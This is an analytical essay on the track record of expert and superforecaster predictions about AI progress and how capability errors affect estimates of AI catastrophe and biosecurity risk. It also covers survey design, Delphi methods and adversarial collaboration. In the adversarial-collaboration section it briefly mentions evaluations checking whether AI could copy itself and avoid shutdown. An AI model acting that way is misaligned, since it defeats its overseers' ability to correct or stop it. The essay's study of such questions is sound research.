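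### Out-of-date experience and professional stake

Someone who tried a model a year ago and found it useless may not realise how much better newer ones are. The virologists who took SecureBio's test may be an example, since all those asked said they did not use language models in their work. But they didn't forecast the test scores, so their habits don't explain the error in those forecasts.

The best test would compare forecasters' accuracy with which models they had used and when. None of the surveys discussed so far seems to have published such a comparison. AI Digest's survey comes fairly close because OpenAI announced o3 while people were still answering. The median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The news made the forecasts much more accurate, but it was about a test score, not personal experience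 with a model. The people who answered early may also have differed from those who answered late.

Experts usually revise their views only slightly when they answer the same question again. LEAP asked its panel in mid-2025 and again nine months later how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, but this brought them closer to the experts, so it doesn't show that they learned faster.

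Personal experience doesn't always correct a forecast, either, as the programmers in METR's trial showed.

Specialists may also have underestimated neural networks because they stood to lose status, and perhaps funding, if one replaced the method they had spent their careers on. ECMWF's roadmap mentioned defensiveness among domain scientists, but not whether defensive scientists made worse forecasts about AI.

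There is little direct evidence on whether the prospect of AI replacing experts' methods affects their forecasts. The closest is LEAP's finding that its different types of expert made similar forecasts. Murphy and colleagues say this calls into question the popular idea that industry staff are more optimistic. But LEAP did not compare people whose methods AI might replace with people whose methods were safe, so its finding can't settle the question.

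Several cases count against professional stake as a general explanation. Superforecasters had no career in mathematics or AI to protect, yet they gave AI a lower chance of winning olympiad gold than the experts did. Radiologists had much to lose, and their doubts about Hinton's forecast proved justified. The other errors do not require a motive either. Tversky and Kahneman found that people made many of the same mistakes even when encouraged and paid to be accurate.

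### The forecasters' written reasons

Forecasters' explanations offer a more direct view of what they were thinking. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of reasons from LEAP's first three surveys. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and their explanations averaged 92 words. The table sets some of the reasons for expecting slow progress beside what has happened since:

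| Reason for a low forecast | Subject | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The fastest progress is already over | FrontierMath | Scores reached 94% by September 2026 |
| Current models lack deep creativity | Millennium problems | AI solved Navier–Stokes in September 2026 |
| AI executives exaggerate | General progress | Amodei's forecast for code missed its deadlines, but Hassabis's forecast for mathematics was nearly right |
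| Drugs take over ten years to win approval | Sales of drugs discovered by AI | Too early to say |
| Other work becomes a bottleneck | Change in practice | Programmers wrote far more code, but finished software grew much less |

Claims that models lacked some essential ability have held up poorly, while arguments about slow institutions and bottlenecks have held up better or have not yet been tested. One panellist compared the economy to a shipping route, where a bottleneck in the Panama Canal matters more as shipping elsewhere increases. Demirer and colleagues later measured something similar in software.

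One mathematician, citing "domain expertise", gave a low forecast on the Millennium problems. The mathematician wrote that AI could get new results with known techniques, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy. That may have been a fair description of the models of 2025, but the mathematician mistakenly treated it as a limit on the whole approach.

An optimistic panellist thought the Riemann hypothesis was especially well suited to work with AI, and compared it to the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians proved in 1976 with extensive help from a computer. The panellist wrote that much of the intellectual work on that theorem was putting the problem into a form that machines could handle. Williams notes that Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as computer code instead of a traditional paper, so the comparison was a good one.

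The same facts often led panellists to opposite conclusions. One thought the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release gave little reason to expect rapid progress in the next five years. Another thought recent progress had been "qualitatively immense" and expected much more. They disagreed about how to interpret the record, so more benchmark scores might not have resolved the disagreement.

AI Digest's respondents wrote much less, and some of their errors look more like haste than bias. A few respondents predicted scores above the estimated maximum of 1.82 on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning tasks. Of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts, 22 did so too vaguely for Epoch AI to tell exactly what they had extrapolated.

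Forecasters may settle on a number by instinct and then look for arguments to support it, so their written reasons may not explain their forecasts. Murphy and colleagues also had not yet scored most of the forecasts, so they could not test whether people who gave certain reasons were more accurate.

### Experts within their speciality

Specialists may also be no better than others at forecasting, even without any bias about AI. Philip Tetlock, who later helped create LEAP, collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 political and economic experts for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts were hardly more accurate within their own speciality than on subjects they followed only through the news. The worst forecasts were long-range predictions that experts with one big theory made about their own subject.

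Bilalić and colleagues cite another of Tetlock's findings, that political scientists whose predictions failed tended to keep their theories and discount the evidence. AlQuraishi, Dueben and Litt all publicly changed their minds instead. They may not be typical, because researchers who don't want to revisit a bad forecast are unlikely to write essays about it.

Tetlock's results and the chess experiments seem to conflict, since the strongest chess players were the least prone to fixation. Feedback may explain the difference. Chess players find out quickly and often whether a move was good, while political experts may wait years to learn whether a forecast was right. Weather forecasters get daily feedback on their forecasts but very little practice in predicting how their own methods will change. They could therefore be excellent at predicting the weather but no better than outsiders at predicting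 changes in their methods.

### The case that no bias is needed

Perhaps the specialists made reasonable forecasts about events that were hard to foresee. Suppose a breakthrough is equally likely to arrive at any time, with an average wait of ten years. The chance that it arrives within t years is

1 − e^(−t/10)

which is 18% for two years. A specialist who correctly says that the average wait is ten years will therefore look at least eight years too slow almost one time in five.

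Forecasts about distant dates also create a misleading record. Suppose experts say in 2025 that something will probably happen around 2031. If it happens in 2026, we already know their date was too late, but if it won't happen until 2040, we won't know for years that their date was too early. For now, every such forecast whose event has happened underestimated the speed of change, even if the experts have no bias. This weakens the evidence from the virology test and from LEAP's forecasts for 2030.

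Questions about a fixed date that has passed avoid this problem, and they give mixed results. AI Digest let respondents give ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On the four benchmarks whose results Epoch AI did not later revise, about 80% of the ranges contained the result. These respondents were far better calibrated than people in most of the older studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, where about 30% of answers fell outside ranges that people were 98% sure of. But AI Digest's respondents were overconfident about revenue, and only 58% of their ranges contained the result. Fewer than half of the respondents gave ranges, and four benchmarks are too few to establish that the respondents were unbiased.

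The first round of Steinhardt's contest is harder to explain without bias. The MATH and MMLU results were both above the range that forecasters had given a 90% chance. If those ranges were sound and each left a 5% chance of a higher result, the chance of both results being higher was between 0.25%, if they were independent, and 5%, if they always rose together. Bad luck is possible, but the same forecasters also forecast far too low a MATH score for the following year.

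If an advance depends on one unusual team, others should take a while to match it. This is roughly what happened in protein structure, where the runner-up in 2020 was well behind AlphaFold 2. In weather, Keisler, NVIDIA, Huawei and Google DeepMind all published strong models within eleven months. These weren't independent discoveries, because the teams learned from one another, but they still suggest that by 2021 the advance was within reach of many groups. Specialists' failure to foresee the advance is therefore easier to explain without bias for AlphaFold 2 than for weather.

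## Asking experts about AI risk

Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI depend heavily on expert judgement, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count. Specialists have often been wrong about how fast AI would improve, so their risk estimates may be wrong too. The estimates also depend on how researchers choose the experts, word the questions and combine the answers.

### Whether the record should change risk estimates

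The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked its AI experts and superforecasters about two outcomes. A catastrophe meant that AI killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives these medians:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
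|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The tournament's results don't yet show whether the experts' or the superforecasters' risk estimates are better. The experts' extinction forecast for 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and the experts also did better on the AI benchmarks. But when the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their long-run risk estimates, the correlations were all close to zero. The accuracy scores seem to combine all the resolved questions, including those on hydrogen and nuclear weapons, so they could hide a link specific to AI.

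There is a more direct argument that slow capability forecasts make risk estimates too low. If only very capable AI could cause a catastrophe, then

P(catastrophe) = P(capability) × P(catastrophe | capability)

A forecaster who puts the first factor at half its true value will also halve the product. The tournament's participants seemed to reason this way. In a survey afterwards, they estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because only some participants answered.)

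Superforecasters who assumed AGI would arrive still estimated half the risk that experts did without that assumption. Different expectations about when AGI will arrive therefore explain only part of the disagreement between the two groups.

Forecasters who underestimate AI capabilities may not underestimate the risk, because they may also overestimate the chance that a capability leads to catastrophe. Some forecasts of AI's impact have been far too high, such as those of how much it would help laboratory beginners and experienced programmers. If a capability is twice as likely as forecasters think but half as likely to lead to catastrophe, the two errors cancel out. However, a trial with beginners is weak evidence about what trained people could do with newer models, and no evidence about AI systems that act on their own. Forecasters have also underestimated some impacts, such as AI companies'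 revenue.

Experts in a more recent survey thought a catastrophe of the same size was more likely if AI progresses faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts that its expert panel, LEAP, made in May and June 2026. If AI progresses slowly up to 2030, the median expert puts the risk at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

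The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that, without either assumption, the experts' median forecasts were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. An expert who held these views and became certain of rapid progress would therefore raise the 2050 estimate to 5%. This 2.5-fold increase is large, but smaller than the sevenfold gap between the two groups' 2050 forecasts in the tournament.

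### An example from biosecurity

The 2025 biosecurity survey by the Forecasting Research Institute shows how an outdated forecast of AI capabilities can affect a risk estimate. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test. Respondents expected AI to reach that level only after 2030.

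Suppose a reader gives the capability a probability of p, and uses 0.3% as the risk without it. Then

risk = (1 − p) × 0.3% + p × 1.5%

| Chance that AI has the capability | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.42% |
| 50% | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1.5% |

OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists when the institute published the study, so the last row applies. A policymaker who quoted the headline figure of 0.3% would have understated the median expert's estimate of the risk in the actual situation by a factor of five.

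The formula simplifies things, because the experts' 0.3% was their overall estimate and already averaged over both possibilities. To find the risk without the capability, x, we have to solve

0.3% = (1 − p) × x + p × 1.5%

If p is 10%, x is about 0.17%. If p were more than 20%, x would be negative, so an expert who held both median views must have thought the capability had at most a 20% chance of arriving in time. These calculations don't affect the last row.

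The 1.5% is also only a judgement, and some evidence suggests it is too high. The 77 people who forecast the laboratory trial gave their estimates after the virology test results came out. Before they learned the trial's result, their median estimate of the chance of a similar but slightly broader kind of outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%. If the first survey's conditional forecast was a good guide to people's reactions, their median should have been closer to 1.5%. The difference may be because they didn't know about the test results, or because the two surveys had different participants and wording. People may also overestimate how much a future test score will alarm them.

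### Capability, consequence and safeguard

The biosecurity survey was useful because it asked separately whether AI would gain a capability, what would follow, and how much safeguards would help. When one of these changes, readers can update that part of the estimate without a new survey.

The survey's safeguard questions worked in the same way. The median expert put the epidemic risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their models harder to trick into giving dangerous help, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. So the experts expected these measures to remove

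(1.25 − 0.4) / (1.25 − 0.3) ≈ 89%

of the added risk. This is much more useful to a government than a single risk estimate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, makes the general point that a 20% chance of some event tells decision-makers little about whether a particular action would change that chance.

Splitting a question can also show where people disagree. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study on the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. The ten superforecasters' estimate rose from 8% to 18% when they assumed that AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects. The estimate from the eight experts in AI forecasting was about 20% with or without that assumption, so most of the gap between the groups disappeared.

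The groups remained far apart on what faster progress would do to society. METR asked about four extreme outcomes, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. The superforecasters' median probability estimates were all below 0.5%, while the experts' were all above 18%. Both groups' estimates rose when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap did not close. METR calls these results only suggestive because so few people took part.

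Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition never comes true, and people may interpret the condition differently. In METR's survey, the experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration meant AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split, so some of the remaining gap between the groups may come from imagining different scenarios.

### Current tests and trends

Experts can't estimate present risk well if they don't know what current models can do. In the biosecurity study, the institute worked with SecureBio to test models on the capability the experts were forecasting. The tests revealed the experts' error within months. Otherwise, it might have gone unnoticed until someone else happened to run them. This check is possible only for capabilities that have a test, and a high score doesn't show that people can use the model to cause harm.

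Survey organisers can also give forecasters recent data and the trend it implies. In AI Digest's survey about 2025, many respondents started from an old revenue figure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* suggests that respondents did worse at predicting real-world effects than benchmarks partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

LEAP's questions on cybercrime show how a trend can serve as a check. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. The table continues that rate and compares it with the median expert's forecasts:

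| Year | Trend | Forecast if AI progress is slow | Forecast if it is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $27 billion | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $43 billion | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $87 billion | $46 billion | $70 billion |

By 2031, even the rapid-progress forecast is below the trend. The experts could be right, since losses can't grow at 27% a year forever and the figures also depend on how many victims report a crime. But a survey that showed them the first column could have included a question about why they expected growth to slow.

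Giving experts trend data also has risks. They can anchor on the numbers they see, and trends sometimes break, as the one on the MATH benchmark did after 2021. Showing more than one plausible trend might help, though none of the surveys discussed here seems to have tested this with a randomised comparison.

### Choosing and combining experts

No single group has been reliably best at forecasting AI, so there is a good case for asking field specialists, AI researchers and superforecasters. A virologist knows how experiments fail, an AI researcher knows which methods are improving, and a superforecaster has practice with probabilities. Organisers can then take the median of their answers. Doing so improved accuracy in the 2022 tournament by roughly one standard deviation.

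The median matters especially for small probabilities, because one high answer can dominate an average. If five experts answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 5% and 40%, the average is 9.1%, mostly because of the last answer. The median is 0.5%. But the median would still be 0.5% if the last person had answered 99%. If that person has seen evidence that the others haven't, the median hides the most important answer. Publishing the full range as well reduces this problem.

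Taking the median forecast can't correct for who takes part. Readers and participants raised this problem in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out but only 19% of the superforecasters did, and suggested that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Nobody has tested that explanation, but the dropout rate alone is a reason not to treat these experts as typical.

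The same selection bias affects surveys on newer subjects. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts when computers might become capable of subjective experience. The median estimate was a 20% chance by 2030. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who considered the subject important, and they trust the experts' reasons more than their numerical estimates.

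Another approach is to give more weight to experts who do well on test questions. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces this to work by Cooke in 1991 and describes structured methods of this kind as standard in high-stakes fields. In Cooke's method, experts answer questions from their field whose answers the researchers know or will soon learn. They give ranges instead of single numbers, and they earn weight for ranges that are both reliable and narrow. Here is a simplified example with ten test questions and ranges that should each have a 90% chance of containing the answer:

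| Expert | Ranges containing the answer | Width of ranges | Weight | Estimate of some annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | Narrow | 0.7 | 1% |
| B | 4 of 10 | Narrow | 0 | 10% |
| C | 10 of 10 | Very wide | 0.3 | 2% |

If B's ranges were as reliable as B thinks, four or fewer correct ones would happen only about once in 7,000 tries, so B gets no weight. C is reliable but uninformative and gets less weight than A. The combined estimate is

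0.7 × 1% + 0 × 10% + 0.3 × 2% = 1.3%

compared with 4.3% if all three counted equally. (The weights here are invented, and the full method combines whole probability distributions.)

It is hard to find test questions that resemble the real one. AI Digest's respondents gave reliable ranges for benchmark scores but ranges that were too narrow for revenue, so weighting them by their accuracy on benchmarks could have favoured people who were worse at forecasting revenue. In the tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with forecasts of catastrophe, which suggests that weighting people by it would not have changed the risk estimate much in either direction. Cooke's method is more promising for intermediate questions, such as how many beginners will complete a laboratory task.

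### Structured discussion

Experts can learn from one another, but in an ordinary meeting the most senior or confident person may have too much influence. The Delphi method tries to avoid this by having experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. Several recent studies of AI risk use a version called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how it works:

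1. Each expert studies the background material, makes a first estimate alone and writes down the reasons.
2. The organisers collect the estimates, and the group discusses the main disagreements.
3. Each expert makes a second estimate, which may be the same as the first.
4. The organisers combine the results.

According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), discussion among experts is meant to clear up ambiguous language, encourage critical thinking and share evidence, not to produce agreement. In that study, cybersecurity experts saw the hardest task a hypothetical model could solve on Cybench, a security benchmark, and estimated how likely a group with such a model would be to develop malware successfully. Repeating the question with harder tasks produced a curve relating benchmark scores to risk. An analyst can look up a new model's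 score on the curve, but the curve's accuracy depends on the experts' judgement of what the score means in practice.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) extended this to whole attacks. For each item, experts gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two extremes. Letting experts state their own confidence is meant to reduce overconfidence, but the method takes a lot of work. A single model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses had ten risk factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to supply 50 sets of estimates with reasons, and may have started to guess when tired.

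Delphi studies can also be large. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the method with 272 experts from several countries. But a large panel can still be wrong if discussion spreads a mistake, as it probably did with the 2022 tournament's forecasts of training costs.

Researchers have begun to use language models for some of this work. *Scalable Delphi* examines whether they can stand in for a panel of experts, and cites an earlier study in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's but showed a positive bias. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which several leading models estimate catastrophic risks every week. According to its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model does its own research, gives reasons for its estimates, and estimates how the risks would change if AI advanced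 faster or slower than expected.

Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. He lists conditional forecasts among the things they have not yet shown they can do. A good record on elections and prices also doesn't prove that AI forecasters or superforecasters can estimate extinction risk well.

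### Adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 skeptics for an "adversarial collaboration". Everyone in the concerned group was a domain expert, and nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation.

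For eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

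The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with the skeptics giving a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. They disagreed much more about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The two groups gave fairly similar chances of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics.

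This is strong evidence that better capability forecasts alone would not alarm skeptics. At least in this group, most of the disagreement would remain even if the skeptics expected human-level AI sooner.

The participants also searched for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their minds. The institute describes a concerned person who starts at 25% and identifies an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. These figures are consistent because

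0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they would give under each of the two possible answers to the crux, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. The value of the crux depends on how far apart those two estimates are.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants' answers implied that learning the result would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Near-term economic effects and many kinds of AI progress were even less useful as cruxes.

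Adversarial collaboration, at least in this form, is a poor way to reach a shared estimate but a good way to find out what people disagree about. The study can't establish how common each view is, because it had only 22 participants and its concerned group came through the project's funder and the effective altruism community. The gap between estimates may also matter less for policy than it seems. One skeptic thought a 1% risk and a 25% risk of an AI disaster called for the same response.

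### Scoring forecasts against other people's

Nobody can reward an accurate forecast for 2100 soon enough to affect the forecaster's work, so the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those whose predictions came closest to what the others actually said scored highest. Some evidence suggests that people who score well on this measure also make better short-range forecasts.

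The best scorers gave much lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth, the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The experts' median was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all experts, but the 0.24% comes from just five people.

Hadshar advises caution because superforecasters were better than experts at predicting what other superforecasters would say, but not at predicting what experts would say. Superforecasters are a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another, so familiarity could explain their advantage.

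*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. The researchers think participants may have looked mainly for evidence that confirmed their views, since nobody could soon prove them wrong about the distant future. This is a reason to doubt the most extreme forecasts, but it doesn't show that the people who misjudged others' opinions also misjudged AI.

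A more basic weakness is that reciprocal scoring can't detect an error everyone shares. In 2022, someone who privately expected AI to win olympiad gold by 2025 could have scored well by predicting that the other forecasters would call it unlikely. That score would have measured how well this person understood the other forecasters, not the accuracy of their own forecast about AI. If a whole field underestimates AI, people with typical views may find it easiest to predict their peers and so look the most skilled.

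Researchers can partly avoid the problem by asking about smaller harms that may happen sooner. LEAP asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters give even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, so these forecasts may be easier to check than estimates of extinction. They would still be weak evidence about disasters millions of times larger.

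### A dispute over wording

A question in LEAP's first survey in 2025 shows how easily a small change in wording can alter what a forecast means. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. The report originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid one. titotal, a blogger who took up a criticism by another reader, Yarrow Bouchard, explained that the experts had not been asked for that probability. Three questions had become mixed up:

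- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer in 2030?
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030?

The survey asked the third question, a footnote described the second and the main text reported the answers as if they were to the first. These can have very different answers. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert is 90% sure that most of the panel will recognise it, and if it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that the panel will wrongly choose "rapid" anyway. The answer to the second question is then

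0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

For the third question, suppose an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance thinks about 85% of panellists will choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% will if it doesn't. LEAP scores by squared error, so the expert's best answer is the probability-weighted average of the two results, or about 35%. If LEAP scored by the absolute size of the error, the best answer would be the median result, which is 20%. So an expert whose real belief is 23% could correctly answer 20%, 35% or 36%.

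Few panellists are likely to have done this calculation in the middle of a long survey, and the scenarios filled more than three pages. One superforecaster later said that he had misread the question. Nobody knows how many others mistook it for the simpler question, so the 23% is hard to interpret.

The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design on the grounds that a question about the panel's verdict can be scored even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was. Ezra Karger of the institute added that the panel's collective view is more useful than that of one stubborn member, and that the report's main findings did not depend on this question. titotal accepted much of this but recommended asking for the probability directly and adding separate questions that can be scored.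 That seems the better design because it would separate experts' views of AI from their views of the panel.

Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario included a lot of progress, such as household robots that can load a dishwasher. Someone who expected less had no suitable option. The institute replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. A list of scenarios can still suggest to respondents what counts as a normal rate of progress.

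The format of the answer can matter even more. In one of the institute's surveys, members of the public gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 when they answered with a percentage. When others answered with odds, after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to the subject or to probabilities. But the two medians differ by a factor of 750,000, so even a much smaller effect could greatly change an expert's estimate. A survey can check for this by randomly assigning experts to the two formats.

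Even when a question is worded precisely, checking only whether a forecast came true can miss how close events came to it. In 2026 LEAP asked when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave even odds that it would happen by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count as restricting a release because the models were already out.

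### Moving every date forward

Even if experts keep expecting AI capabilities too late, there are several reasons not to apply a single correction that moves all their dates earlier. The best evidence for such a correction is Todd's comparison of recent forecasts.

The record of past forecasts doesn't show how much to correct new ones. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The panel's FrontierMath forecast had been more than four years too late, and subtracting four years from the AGI date gives 2046. But AI reached the forecast score in less than a quarter of the time the experts had expected, and cutting the 24-year wait for AGI to a quarter gives 2032. These two corrections are based on the same error but differ by 14 years.

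Some forecasts would also get worse, including those in the 2016 survey of AI researchers and the AI Digest forecasts that were already accurate or too high.

Experts may also have corrected themselves already. The Forecasting Research Institute found that when LEAP repeated its question about AI's effect on society nine months later, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level on a ten-level scale, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. Most changed theirs by one level or less, if at all. Adjusting for the 2025 errors might still be right for them, but it would count the same evidence twice for those who had already learned from it.

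Most importantly, if a capability arrives earlier than expected, harm won't necessarily arrive equally early. In biology, assuming faster progress would have corrected the forecast for the virology test but made the forecast for laboratory beginners worse. It is safer to replace the capability forecast with a current test result, then ask separately about consequences and safeguards. Forecasts of consequences may need a correction too, but researchers can't estimate it without many more records of how often people try to use AI for harm, how often they succeed and what stops them.
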